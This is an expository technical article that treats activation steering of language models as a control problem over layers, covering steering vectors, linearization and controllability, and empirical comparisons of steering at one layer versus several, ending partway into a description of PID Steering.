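# Activation steering as control of a network's layer trajectory

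## Steering vectors, layers as time steps, and the terms of control theory

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior as it runs by adding vectors to its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, without changing its weights or input. To make a chatbot flatter its users less, an engineer could retrain its weights or add an instruction to its prompt. With steering, the engineer instead looks for a direction in the activations that is associated with flattery and subtracts some of it on every run.

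Control theory is the branch of engineering mathematics that studies how to influence systems whose state changes over time, such as aircraft, power grids and chemical plants. It can be applied to steering because a language model processes text in a fixed sequence of layers, each working on the output of the one before, so the layer number can be treated as time. The activations are then the system's state, and the added vectors are the control inputs. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, set out this interpretation for generative models in general, and several groups have built steering methods on it.

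### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of some fixed length d. In GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 that served for much of the early steering work, d is 1,600. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream: the vector that the model keeps for each token, and that every layer reads and adds to. Each layer works in two stages. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, processes each token by itself. With $x_k$ for the vector before layer k, and leaving out the other tokens that attention also reads, *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) gives the update in this form:

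$$x_k' = x_k + \mathrm{Attn}_k(\mathrm{Norm}(x_k)), \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k' + \mathrm{MLP}_k(\mathrm{Norm}(x_k'))$$

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size before a stage uses it. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and uses these scores to pick the next token.

The plus signs matter for steering because they mean that neither stage overwrites the stream. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) attributes the possibility of steering to this, since a vector added at one layer carries through to every later layer. The vector has its effect in two ways. It stays in the stream to the end, because later layers only add to it, and it changes the input to each later layer, which changes what that layer adds. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) separates these two parts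 by writing the steered output as the added vector plus a remainder. The remainder is the hard part because it depends on everything the later layers do.

The sequence of vectors that a token passes through from the first layer to the last is its layer trajectory. Steering bends that trajectory.

### Steering vectors and their coefficients

Turner and colleagues popularized a steering method that needs very little compute in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). They ran the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", recorded the residual stream at a chosen layer for each, and subtracted one recording from the other. Then they added a multiple of the difference to the residual stream at the start of a new prompt. When they did this at layer 6 of GPT-2 XL with a multiple of five, the model could continue "I hate you because" with a compliment.

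A single pair of prompts also carries whatever else happens to distinguish them. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair repeated one multiple-choice question $p_i$, once with the letter $c_i^+$ of the answer that shows the behavior and once with the letter $c_i^-$ of the opposite answer. They recorded the activations $a_k$ at the answer letter and took the mean difference over all N pairs:

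$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a_k(p_i, c_i^{+}) - a_k(p_i, c_i^{-})\right]$$

Both prompts contain the same question, so most of the question's contribution cancels out. But "A" and "B" are different tokens, so the activations always fall into two groups by letter. Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions to see whether they also fell into groups by behavior.

A mean of differences equals a difference of means, so the pairing helps with noise but the formula does not need it. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) states the method in its general form: collect one set of prompts that shows the behavior to elicit and another that shows the behavior to suppress, average the activations of each set at one layer, and subtract. This is the difference-in-means vector, and it is the starting point for nearly every method that treats steering as control. The steering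 step itself is a single addition,

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha v,$$

where the number α is the steering coefficient. A positive α should strengthen the behavior and a negative one weaken it; at zero the model runs as usual. Its size means little by itself. What reaches the stream is the product αv, so a coefficient of 2 on a long vector is a bigger push than a coefficient of 2 on a short one. The length of the stream also differs from layer to layer, which makes the same push a large disturbance in one place and a small one in another. Panickssery and colleagues settled such matters by trial. They tried every layer with coefficients of 1 and −1, kept the layer with the largest effect, and stayed within a range of coefficients at which the text still read well.

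This reasoning has a gap. The averages show where examples with the trait differ from examples without it, but not whether pushing activations along that difference will change what the model writes. That depends on the later layers, and activations at layer k contain nothing that those layers have computed. A vector can therefore detect a trait very well but steer it poorly. Judging how well it steers requires following the push through the rest of the network, and this is where the control-theoretic description starts to be useful.

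### The network as a controlled system

Write L for the number of layers and $f_k$ for everything that layer k does to the stream, additions included. A steered run then follows

$$x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k + u_k), \qquad k = 0, 1, \ldots, L-1.$$

The state $x_k$ is the residual-stream vector before layer k, and the control input $u_k$ is the vector that the controller adds to $x_k$. The horizon is L, the number of layers, because there is nothing left to steer after the last one. The output y is whatever one chooses to measure at the end. In *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, Zhang (2026) allows y to be a single number, such as a sentiment or refusal score, or a short list of numbers, such as the logits of four answer options.

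Ordinary steering at a single layer m is the special case in which $u_m = \alpha v$ and every other input is zero. If all inputs are zero, the equation describes the unsteered model. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) adds the input after the layer instead, as $x_{k+1} = f_k(x_k) + u_k$. Except at the two ends of the network, this only changes the numbering, because adding a vector after layer k is the same as adding it before layer k+1.

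In practice a controller can add to the network only through a limited set of actuators, each defined by a place and a direction, so it cannot choose $u_k$ freely from all $d$ dimensions. Zhang defines a place as a layer, a component within it, a token position and a slice of the vector. Each direction at a place counts as a separate actuator. With one direction $v_k$ per layer, the input is $u_k = w_k v_k$, and the controller sets only the number $w_k$ at each layer.

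An engineer controlling a language model, unlike one controlling a chemical plant, knows every $f_k$ exactly, can read the complete state at every step, and can repeat a run as often as she likes. These properties make control easier, but the state has thousands of dimensions, the layers are strongly nonlinear, and the system is time-varying because each layer differs from the last.

The full state of the network is the set of residual streams of all tokens, but researchers usually follow only the last token's stream, since the model predicts the next token from it. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, hold all other tokens at their unsteered values. Within one run, this introduces no error. A token in these models can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so a push on the last token leaves the earlier streams unchanged.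 The simplification does exclude pushing on earlier tokens to influence the last one.

The other simplification concerns text longer than one token. A model writes by running all its layers once per token (a forward pass), appending the result and starting over. Skifstad and colleagues ignore this loop when they plan their inputs, and apply the controller again in each pass. Their plan for one pass therefore misses a real effect on the next: a steered token becomes part of the context, and later tokens can attend to its altered residual stream. Skifstad and colleagues suggest treating the random choice of tokens as an outside disturbance, as an autopilot treats gusts of wind.

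### Linearization and the gain of a layer

Nonlinear systems rarely permit exact answers, so control engineers start from a reference run and ask what small departures from it do. Take the unsteered run on some prompt, with states $\bar{x}_0, \ldots, \bar{x}_L$, and let $\delta x_k = x_k - \bar{x}_k$ be the departure of the steered run. To first order,

$$\delta x_{k+1} \approx A_k(\delta x_k + u_k), \qquad A_k = \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x}\bigg|_{\bar{x}_k}.$$

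The matrix $A_k$ is the Jacobian of the layer. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which coordinate $i$ of the stream after the layer changes with coordinate $j$ of the stream before it. Because a layer adds to the stream, its Jacobian has the form $I + M_k$, where the identity matrix $I$ passes the departure on unchanged and $M_k$ describes how the departure changes what the layer adds.

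To follow a push from layer k to the end, multiply the Jacobians along the way:

$$\Phi_k = A_{L-1}A_{L-2}\cdots A_k, \qquad \delta x_L \approx \sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\Phi_k u_k.$$

The main convenience of the linear approximation is the sum on the right, in which each layer's input contributes to the final state and the contributions add without interfering. In the real network they do interfere, since an early push changes the state that later layers act on. Skifstad and colleagues tested how well the approximation holds before building on it. They also chose a different reference run, the average trajectory of examples that have the desired trait.

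Suppose now that the output is a single score $y = c^\top x_L$, where c is a fixed direction at the last layer, for instance the steering vector computed there. The gain of layer k is the change in this score per unit of steering at that layer:

$$g_k = c^\top \Phi_k v_k.$$

A large gain means the later layers preserve or amplify the push in the direction that affects the final score. A gain near zero means they redirect or cancel it, and a negative gain means they reverse it. The gain thus makes the difference between a detector and a lever precise. One can compute it from the Jacobians or measure it directly. Nettasinghe and Joseph measure it by adding a small multiple $\epsilon v_k$ before layer k in one run, subtracting it in another, and dividing the difference between the two final scores by 2ε. Either method gives the gain for only one prompt, because a different prompt has a different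 reference run and therefore different Jacobians and gains. Nettasinghe and Joseph also give a formula that uses the gains to divide a fixed effort among the layers.

### Controllability, the Gramian and energy

Stanford University's *Controllability and state transfer* (2003), a set of lecture slides, puts the basic problem as a pair of questions: to which states can an input take the system, and how does one find a small input that does it? The textbook setting is the linear time-varying system

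$$x_{k+1} = A_k x_k + B_k w_k,$$

in which the columns of $B_k$ are the directions that the actuators can push at step k and $w_k$ holds their strengths. The linearized network has this form, with departures in place of states and $B_k = A_k v_k$ for one steering direction per layer.

The set of final states that the allowed inputs can produce is the reachable set. A system is controllable over an interval, in the definition of Ratliff (2022), in *Observability/Controllability*, if for every starting state and every target some input leads from the one to the other. For the linear system there is an exact test, which Glad (2014), in *Linear Systems Lecture 3. Controllability*, derives by writing out the recursion. Stack all the input strengths, last layer first, into one long vector w, and let z be the desired change in the final state relative to the run without inputs. Then

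$$z = Rw, \qquad R = \begin{bmatrix} B_{L-1} & A_{L-1}B_{L-2} & \cdots & A_{L-1}\cdots A_1B_0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Each block of R shows where a push at one layer ends up by the last. The system is controllable if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank} R = d,$$

that is, if these end points span all d dimensions. For language models the test comes out trivially at both extremes. If the controller may add any vector it likes just before the last layer, and that layer's Jacobian is invertible, the linear system is controllable with one push. If it has one direction per layer, R has only L columns. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and 1,600 dimensions, so 48 numbers cannot place the final state at will. A user of steering seldom wants that much, though. To move a single score in the linear model, one layer with a nonzero gain is enough.

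A bare yes or no also hides the price. The controllability Gramian measures it:

$$W = RR^\top.$$

For any direction q of length one, $\sqrt{q^\top W q}$ is the farthest that inputs of total energy one can move the final state along q. Energy here means the sum of the squared input strengths. When the steering directions have length one this equals the intervention energy, the summed squared length of all vectors added during a forward pass. If W is invertible, which is the rank condition in another guise, the least energy that produces the change z exactly is

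$$E_{\min}(z) = z^\top W^{-1} z.$$

To illustrate the formula, suppose a network has two layers and two dimensions, and the controller can push only along the first coordinate, with strength $w_0$ before the first layer and $w_1$ before the second. The first layer adds a tenth of any change in the first coordinate to the second, and the second layer passes everything on unchanged. The final change is then $(w_0 + w_1,\; 0.1\,w_0)$. The system is controllable because the two pushes together can produce any change in the two coordinates, although pushing before only one of the layers would not be enough. Moving the first coordinate by one unit without changing the second takes $w_0 = 0$ and $w_1 = 1$, for an energy of 1. Moving the second by one unit without changing the first takes $w_0 = 10$ and $w_1 = -10$, for an energy of 200, half of which goes to cancelling the first push's effect on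 the first coordinate.

Umezu and Sato (2025), in *Controllability scores of linear time-varying network systems*, point out that a system can pass the controllability test even though some of its states take too much energy to reach in practice. They study systems in continuous time, where the formulas have the same form. The states they can reach with an energy of at most one form an ellipsoid, which is long in directions that take little energy and short in directions that take a lot. The problem is worse for a language model, because the linear formulas hold only near the reference run. In the toy network, the formulas still work for an input of strength 10, but in a real network such an input may move the state to a region where the Jacobians no longer describe the layers.

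The rank test can also fail when a state is reachable. Glad's opening example is a car whose driver controls the forward speed and the rate at which the front wheels swivel. The car's state has four numbers: two for its position, one for its orientation and one for the angle of the front wheels. In the model linearized at a standstill, the car cannot move sideways. A driver can still move it sideways into a parking space through a sequence of turns and short movements, which a first-order calculation doesn't capture. So when a linearized network fails the rank test, this rules out small, direct routes to a state, but a nonlinear route may still exist.

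### Open loop, closed loop, and two kinds of time

So far nothing has determined when the controller chooses its inputs. In open-loop control it fixes them before the run. Adding the same αv for every prompt is open loop, and so is a carefully optimized schedule of different vectors for different layers, if the schedule no longer changes once the run begins. In closed-loop control the input depends on the state that the controller observes on the way, $u_k = \pi_k(x_k)$, where the rule $\pi_k$ is the feedback law. A simple one uses a setpoint $\beta_k$, a value at which the controller tries to hold some feature of the state:

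$$u_k = (\beta_k - v_k^\top x_k)\,v_k.$$

With $v_k$ of length one, the product $v_k^\top x_k$ measures how strongly the feature is present, and the rule adds exactly what is missing. A prompt that already has the feature at the right strength gets no push, while a constant vector would make it overshoot the target. Feedback also corrects errors in the plan, because if a layer responds differently from its linear approximation, the difference shows up in the next measurement. This requires a measurement at every layer, and the correction is only as good as the feature that the measurement picks up. A loop is closed only if the measurement happens during the run, so a method can calculate error terms layer by layer from stored examples and still be open loop for the current prompt.

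Amo Alonso and Pavone distinguish two time axes, the depth axis, along which the state passes through the layers, and the generation axis, along which the text grows token by token. Each step on the generation axis contains a complete run through the depth axis. Control along the layers has a short, fixed horizon, and once the prompt is given, each step is deterministic. Control along the tokens must handle random sampling and a horizon that can run to thousands of steps, and every correction changes the context for all later ones. A controller can be closed-loop on one axis and open-loop on the other. For example, it might add the same vectors throughout each forward pass but adjust their strength after every token according to the text so far. Most steering research that uses control theory works along the layers, where the tools fit best.

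*Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) surveys how engineers control large networks with few inputs, and the questions it lists for a designer apply almost unchanged to language models. One is what the inputs can reach, which for a language model means which behaviors any steering could produce. Another is where to act, at one layer or many, and at which. The last is how much energy control takes, which in a language model includes the effects of steering on the rest of the text.

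## One layer against several: the direct comparisons

In the linear approximation, steering at one layer with a nonzero gain is enough to move a score, so the reason to steer at more layers is not obvious. Several groups have steered the same behavior at one layer and at several. Steering at two or three layers often moved the score further than steering at one, with some clear exceptions, but in most of these experiments the total steering was also greater when several layers were used.

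### Equal coefficients, unequal doses

Suppose an engineer steers at layer m with coefficient α. To first order, the score changes by $\alpha g_m$. If she instead adds α times each layer's own vector at every layer in a set S of K layers, it changes by

$$\alpha \sum_{k \in S} g_k.$$

Applying the same coefficient α at K layers instead of one multiplies the dose, the total amount of steering in a forward pass, by K. If the layers have similar gains, the effect is about K times as large, and so is the intervention energy. In the linear model, a single layer with coefficient Kα would produce about the same effect, so the larger effect is not a reason to spread the steering across layers.

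An experimenter can hold the dose fixed in two simple ways, which lead to different predictions when the vectors have equal length and the layers have equal gains. Dividing the coefficient by K, the number of steered layers, keeps the summed length of the added vectors constant, and steering several layers should then have no advantage over steering one. Dividing it by √K keeps the energy constant, and the effect should then be √K times as large. This is because energy grows with the square of a vector's length, so several small vectors have less total energy than one large vector with the same summed length. An experimenter can also tune the coefficient separately for one layer and for several, then compare the best result each achieves, whatever the dose.

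The same steering coefficient can have different effects at different layers. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering models between languages, found that a coefficient of 1 was enough for difference-in-means vectors at early layers, while the best value around layer 20 was 5. Strong steering badly damaged the text at early layers but not at late ones. A study that uses one coefficient at every layer therefore favors some layers over others, even before it compares one layer with several.

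### Two or three layers chosen for each input

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, began with the choice of a single layer. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat (32 layers) and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat (40 layers) on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as openness, narcissism and willingness to accept a new goal. For each question, they ran the model with seven steering coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the log-probability of the desired answer minus that of the other answer. The question's steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to these seven values, in effect a gain measured over a wide range of coefficients.

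The best layer to steer, like the gain from steering, depends on the prompt. With difference-in-means vectors, steering each question at its own best layer, picked in hindsight, gave 55% more steerability on Llama and 86% more on Qwen than the best fixed layer for the behavior. To choose the layer in advance, Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict it from an embedding of the prompt, a vector that summarizes its meaning. This raised steerability from 1.26 to 1.50 on Llama and from 1.49 to 1.68 on Qwen, only part of the possible gain. On the newer Qwen3-32B, where the fixed layer worked poorly, it raised steerability from 0.23 to 0.99. The network often misses the best layer, but its choice can still improve on the fixed layer because a question's second- and third-best layers also beat the fixed layer on average.

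They then steered at the two or three layers that the network ranked highest, with the same coefficient at each. They tried difference-in-means vectors and a method called Learn to Steer, in which another small network predicts a separate vector for each input. They added two open-ended tasks, answering truthfully and answering safely. The score for these tasks sums log-probabilities over whole responses, so the slopes are not comparable with those for multiple choice. The table gives the mean steerability with one, two and three layers.

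| Task | Vector | Llama: 1 | 2 | 3 | Qwen: 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Difference in means | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.68 | 2.09 | 2.06 |
| Multiple choice | Learn to Steer | 2.36 | 1.19 | 1.06 | 2.07 | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| Truthfulness | Difference in means | 0.83 | 1.34 | 1.53 | 0.83 | 1.39 | 1.95 |
| Truthfulness | Learn to Steer | 3.18 | 4.76 | 4.90 | 2.58 | 3.28 | 4.36 |
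| Safety | Difference in means | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 5.98 | 6.33 | 6.76 |
| Safety | Learn to Steer | 0.33 | 0.81 | 1.49 | 6.38 | 7.82 | 9.72 |

(The one-layer truthfulness value for difference in means is identical for the two models to three decimals, which may be a slip.)

On multiple choice, two layers were best for difference in means. For Learn to Steer, one layer was best, and adding a second cut steerability roughly in half. This may be because Learn to Steer predicts the whole difference between the activations for the desired and the undesired answer. Adding that difference at one layer already moves the state by about the full amount, so adding it at a second would overshoot. Gadgil and colleagues leave such interactions between layers to future work. On the open-ended tasks, three layers were usually best. The exception is safety on Llama with difference in means, where the confidence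 intervals are wide enough to overlap.

None of these comparisons matches the dose between one layer and several. A second layer adds its own gain to the slope, so extra dose alone would make most of the slopes steeper. The share of inputs with a positive slope is a better guide, because in the linear regime multiplying every coefficient by a positive constant changes the size of a slope but not its sign. On multiple choice with difference in means, the second layer raised this share only from 84.6% to 85.4% on Llama and from 85.4% to 86.0% on Qwen, so most of the gain there could come from the extra dose. On open-ended safety with Learn to Steer, going from one layer to three raised the share from 47% to 62% on Llama and from 69% to 76% on Qwen, which is harder to explain by dose alone. Gadgil and colleagues found no loss of fluency or coherence, but they checked this only for steering at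 one layer.

### A search through every set of three

The three layers with the largest individual effects need not be the best three together. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) tested this in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*. They steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, both with 32 layers, on yes/no questions about six traits, such as conscientiousness and a desire to create allies. For every test question, they tried all 4,960 sets of three layers and measured how much each set raised the probability of the answer that fits the trait. The search requires that answer in advance, so it can't be used in deployment, but it gives an upper bound for other methods.

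On questions where the unsteered model was less than 99% sure of the fitting answer, steering the best set of layers for each question, chosen in hindsight, raised that answer's probability by 32.5 percentage points on Llama and 21.7 on Aya, averaged over the six traits. The best fixed set for a whole trait, also chosen in hindsight, raised it by about 26 and 17 points. A rule that needs far less computation measures the effect of steering each layer alone on the question and picks the three layers with the largest effects. It did nearly as well as the best set for each question, falling short by at most about 2.6 points for any trait over all test questions.

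The rule, which takes little compute, works because the layers hardly interact. The effect of steering two layers together differed from the sum of their separate effects by about 1% of a single layer's effect. The vectors at the effective middle layers also point in similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.65 on Llama and 0.61 on Aya. Steering additional layers therefore mostly adds more of the same push, as the linear approximation assumes.

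When the low-compute rule picked the layers for each question and each layer had a coefficient of 1, steering one, two and three layers raised the average probability of the fitting answer on Llama from 77.6% to 87.5%, 92.8% and 95.3%, respectively. On Aya it rose from 86.8% to 89.2%, 90.3% and 90.7%, so almost all of the gain came from the first two layers. For the less certain questions, even the best three-layer sets often included a bottom layer with practically no effect (a third of the sets on Llama and 61% on Aya).

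Steering more layers could also make results worse. When Nelwan and Wicaksono steered every question at the same layers, chosen for their large average effect, the average on Llama was 85.3% with one layer, 86.4% with two and 82.0% with three. On questions about whether the model has conscious experience, one layer gave 89.2% and three gave 73.6%, below the 81.7% without steering.

For prompts without known answers, they trained a network to rank the layers from the prompt and a classifier to predict whether "Yes" or "No" fits the trait. A gate then makes trial runs with the top layer, the top two and so on, up to five, and keeps the number that most raises the probability of the predicted answer. It used 2.6 layers on average for Llama and 1.8 for Aya. Across all traits, models and coefficient schedules, the gate raised the probability of the fitting answer by 8.8 points, against 8.6 for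 a fixed three layers. It also harmed fluency less. Perplexity, which is higher when a second language model assigns the text a lower probability, rose by 2.0 with the gate and 3.2 with three layers, but nearly all of that difference came from one trait on Llama.

The classifier mattered more than the ranking. Nelwan and Wicaksono built a simpler method with two fixed sets of three layers, one for questions where the classifier predicts "Yes" and one for "No". At three layers, ranking the layers for each question beat this method in only 4 of 12 comparisons on Llama and in none of 12 on Aya. A fixed set of layers tends to push towards one of the two words, so much of the apparent benefit of choosing layers for each input came from knowing which word to push towards. Some of the benefit did come from fitting the layers to the question, since in the exhaustive search a question's own best layers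 did better than those of another question with the same fitting answer in every setting they tested.

### Choosing layers without trial runs

All these selection methods need many steered runs to find out which layers work. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, choose layers from the stored activations that already produced the steering vectors. At each layer k they first rescale every coordinate to unit variance. For each contrastive pair they then subtract the activation for one answer from the activation for the other, which gives one displacement per pair. The mean of the displacements, in the original units, is the steering vector. The score of the layer depends on how widely they scatter. It is the length of the shortest tree of straight lines that connects all the displacements $\Delta_k$ as points in space (their minimum spanning tree):

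$$s_k = \sum_{e \in \mathrm{MST}(\Delta_k)} w(e),$$

where w(e) is the length of the line e. TopoSteer steers at the K layers with the longest trees.

This preference is surprising, since one might expect a single vector to work best where the examples agree. An earlier method, LayerNavigator, favors such layers because it scores how well a layer separates the two classes and how consistently the displacements point along the steering vector. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the two methods can rank layers in opposite orders. If the class means stay fixed while the variation between examples grows by a factor σ, the tree grows in proportion to σ, but LayerNavigator's separation score, $B/(B + \sigma^2 W)$, falls. Here B and W are the variances between and within classes along the steering direction. The claim that layers with more scatter steer better rests on experiments, not on this proof.

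They tested it on the same kind of persona questions, with six traits, five models and a coefficient of 1 at every selected layer. They also tried a variant that first scales every displacement to length one, so that only the scatter of directions counts. They compared both versions with LayerNavigator on each of the five models with one, two and three layers, which makes 15 comparisons. The variant won ten, tied one and lost four, while the original score won seven and lost seven. The table gives the variant's average probability of the fitting answer, in percent.

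| Model | Unsteered | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 72.8 | 81.4 | 77.4 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 82.7 | 87.1 | 84.7 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.3 | 71.8 | 77.6 | 79.7 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.2 | 85.7 | 85.6 | 85.4 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.7 | 83.2 | 83.7 | 83.6 |

Steering two layers worked best on three of the models. On Qwen-7B one layer was best, but steering had almost no effect there. With the original score, Qwen-3B reached 64.9% with one layer and fell to 60.9% with two, below its unsteered level.

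The dose is again unmatched, and on Llama-8B adding more steering almost made up for choosing the layers at random. One, two and three randomly chosen layers gave 80.0%, 83.8% and 85.8%. The three-layer result beat the variant in the table and came within 0.7 points of the best method. On Qwen-3B, random layers stayed below the unsteered level at every count, and the choice of layers could matter a great deal. For conscientiousness, with three layers and the same coefficient, LayerNavigator picked layers 21 to 23 and reached 51.6%, while the TopoSteer variant picked layers 33 to 35 and reached 84.9%.

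A push at one layer changes the activations at later ones, so vectors and scores computed from the unsteered model may be out of date there. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also added the layers one at a time, recomputing the vectors and scores from the steered model after each addition. This made no consistent difference. The three-layer variant's result rose from 84.7% to 85.7% on Llama-8B and fell from 77.4% to 73.1% on Llama-3B. They also ran Nelwan and Wicaksono's per-question method on all five models. It averaged 81.3%, against 78.9% for the original TopoSteer score, but took nearly twice as long.

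### Steering at every layer

The main experiments in *To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025) test MERA, a method that aims to make a model give fewer wrong answers on classification and multiple-choice tasks. At each layer, a linear probe (a weighted sum of the activations) predicts the model's error, and MERA adds a correction only where this prediction exceeds a threshold. If no threshold reliably improves accuracy on separate calibration questions, MERA does not steer at all. Later papers have cited the study for the claim that steering all layers works best, but these experiments did not measure that.

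In the MERA experiments, a method's score is the fraction of errors it removes or, if accuracy falls, minus the fraction of correct answers it destroys. On a set of yes/no questions with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, ordinary difference-in-means steering scored −0.05, and the same kind of vector with MERA's thresholds scored +0.52. The ordinary method steered at one layer with a fixed strength. The MERA version steered at every layer and every token, adjusted the strength to the input, and had the option of not steering at all. The comparison is good evidence for MERA as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from steering at more layers.

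Other evidence on steering all layers is mixed. *First-Order Steering* (2026), which derives steering vectors from the effects of fine-tuning, found that the benefit depends on the model. *Selective Steering* (2026) found that steering all layers uniformly was competitive with choosing layers more carefully, but brittle.

### Comparisons that adjust the dose

Nelwan and Wicaksono repeated their experiments with a coefficient of $1/\sqrt{K}$ at each of K layers, which holds the energy constant apart from differences in length between the layers' vectors. The results changed greatly for the fixed layers with the largest average effect. Averaged over the six traits on Llama, steering at four of these layers with a coefficient of 1 lowered the probability of the fitting answer by 4.0 points and raised perplexity by 143. A coefficient of ½ raised the probability by 10.1 points and perplexity by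 only 3.2, so the harm had come from the strength of the steering and not from the number of layers.

One layer chosen by the same rule, with a coefficient of 1, raised the probability by about 7.8 points. Four layers at half strength used roughly the same energy and raised it by a little over two points more. If all the layers had equal gains, four would have had twice the effect of one, but probabilities near 100% can't rise much further, and the extra layers were by construction weaker on average than the first. The summed length of the vectors also differed, since four at half strength add up to two at full strength. A single layer with a coefficient of 2 might have done as well as the four, but with four times the energy of a single layer with a coefficient of 1.

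Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, tuned the steering strength separately for one layer and for all layers. They steered OLMo-2-7B to write unfaithful answers, which contradict or go beyond a given source text, and used these to train a detector. They judged the steering by how well the detector recognized unfaithful answers from unsteered models, measured by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random unfaithful answer above a random faithful one. Among four single layers tried at six strengths each, layer 6 with a coefficient of 9 gave the best AUROC, 0.692. Steering all layers with a coefficient of 0.7 gave 0.697, so one well-chosen layer worked about as well as all of them for this task.

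The doses behind these two results were very different. The steering vectors had length one, so the energy per token was 9² = 81 for steering the single layer at strength 9 and 32 × 0.7² ≈ 16 for steering all 32 layers at strength 0.7. Steering all layers achieved the same result with a fifth of the energy, but the summed length was two and a half times as large (22.4 against 9). Whether it takes a smaller dose therefore depends on whether dose is measured by energy or by summed length. The result covers one behavior in one model. Nettasinghe and Joseph also compare energies, on GPT-2, but steering papers seldom report them. Deshpande and colleagues also mention that steering all layers avoids the search for the best one.

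Training the vectors removes the need to choose a coefficient, because the training sets their lengths. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. They trained either vectors at every layer together or one vector at a single layer. On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 14.3% on average before training, 43.8% after full fine-tuning of its weights and 42.9% with vectors at all layers. The best single vector, at layer 16, raised the score to 40.1%, achieving 87% of the gain from fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B the corresponding scores were 11.7%, 26.4% and 25.8%, and the best single vector, at layer 9, reached 24.7%.

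The choice of layer still mattered. On Qwen, single vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21%. The vector at the last layer recovered about half the gain from fine-tuning, largely by making answers begin with "To". Sinii and colleagues got about three quarters of that vector's improvement just by adding "To" to the end of the prompt.

In these tests, where the model sampled each token from its probabilities, no single vector did as well as vectors at all layers, though several did when the model always chose its most probable token. The gap under sampling is unlikely to come from too small a dose, because training could have lengthened the single vector if that had helped. Sinii and colleagues suggest that a single vector acts on the right mechanism but leaves the probabilities for the next token too spread out. The layers also seem to contribute different things. By the time the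 change from an early vector reached a much later layer, it was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained there. In Nelwan and Wicaksono's models, by contrast, the difference-in-means vectors pointed in similar directions across the middle layers, so steering at a second layer mostly repeated the first.

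## PID Steering: correcting the error that remains from layer to layer

When an engineer steers several layers, the push at each layer should be small if earlier pushes have removed most of a trait, and larger if the layers in between have brought it back. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, by researchers at the National University of Singapore and elsewhere, proposes computing these pushes with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a method that goes back to work on automatic ship steering in the 1920s. Such a controller computes each correction from the present error, the sum of past errors and the latest change in the error. In PID Steering, each layer is one time step, and the error is the gap between the average activations of two sets of examples.

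### Existing steering as proportional control

Let $r_k$ be the difference-in-means vector at layer k. It can also be read as an error, because it is what the examples without the desired behavior lack on average. Adding a multiple of it,

$$u_k = K_p r_k,$$

is proportional control, and the steering coefficient plays the part of $K_p$. (Control engineers call $K_p$ a gain, but it is a setting of the controller and has nothing to do with the gain of a layer.)

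The team describes three existing methods in this way. The first simply adds difference-in-means vectors to the activations. The second, directional ablation, removes the activations' component along the steering vector. The third, Mean-AcT (mean activation transport) by Rodriguez and colleagues, can compute its vectors one layer after another. Only ablation responds to the current prompt, because it is equivalent to the feedback rule with a setpoint of zero. The other two add vectors computed beforehand.

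To see how the error moves through the network, take N pairs of examples, one with the behavior and one without, and let $e_k^{(i)}$ be the difference between the two activations of pair i. Steering adds the same $u_k$ to every example without the behavior, so the difference that enters the layer is $e_k^{(i)} - u_k$. To first order, the layer multiplies it by the Jacobian $A_k^{(i)}$ of that pair. Averaging over all pairs gives

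$$r_{k+1} \approx \bar{A}_k (r_k - u_k) + w_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(A_k^{(i)} - \bar{A}_k\right)\left(e_k^{(i)} - r_k\right),$$

where $\bar{A}_k$ is the mean Jacobian. The extra term $w_k$ is the disturbance. It appears because the average of a product differs from the product of the averages whenever the pairs' Jacobians and differences vary together. The curvature that a first-order calculation leaves out adds to it. The team treats $w_k$ as coming from outside, as an engineer would treat wind. That is a simplification, because a shared push affects each pair differently and so changes the disturbance at later layers.

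With proportional control, the equation becomes $r_{k+1} = (1-K_p)\bar{A}_k r_k + w_k$. If the Jacobian and the disturbance settle to constant values $\bar{A}$ and $w$, and $K_p$ lies in the stable range, the error settles to

$$r_{ss} = \left(I - (1-K_p)\bar{A}\right)^{-1} w.$$

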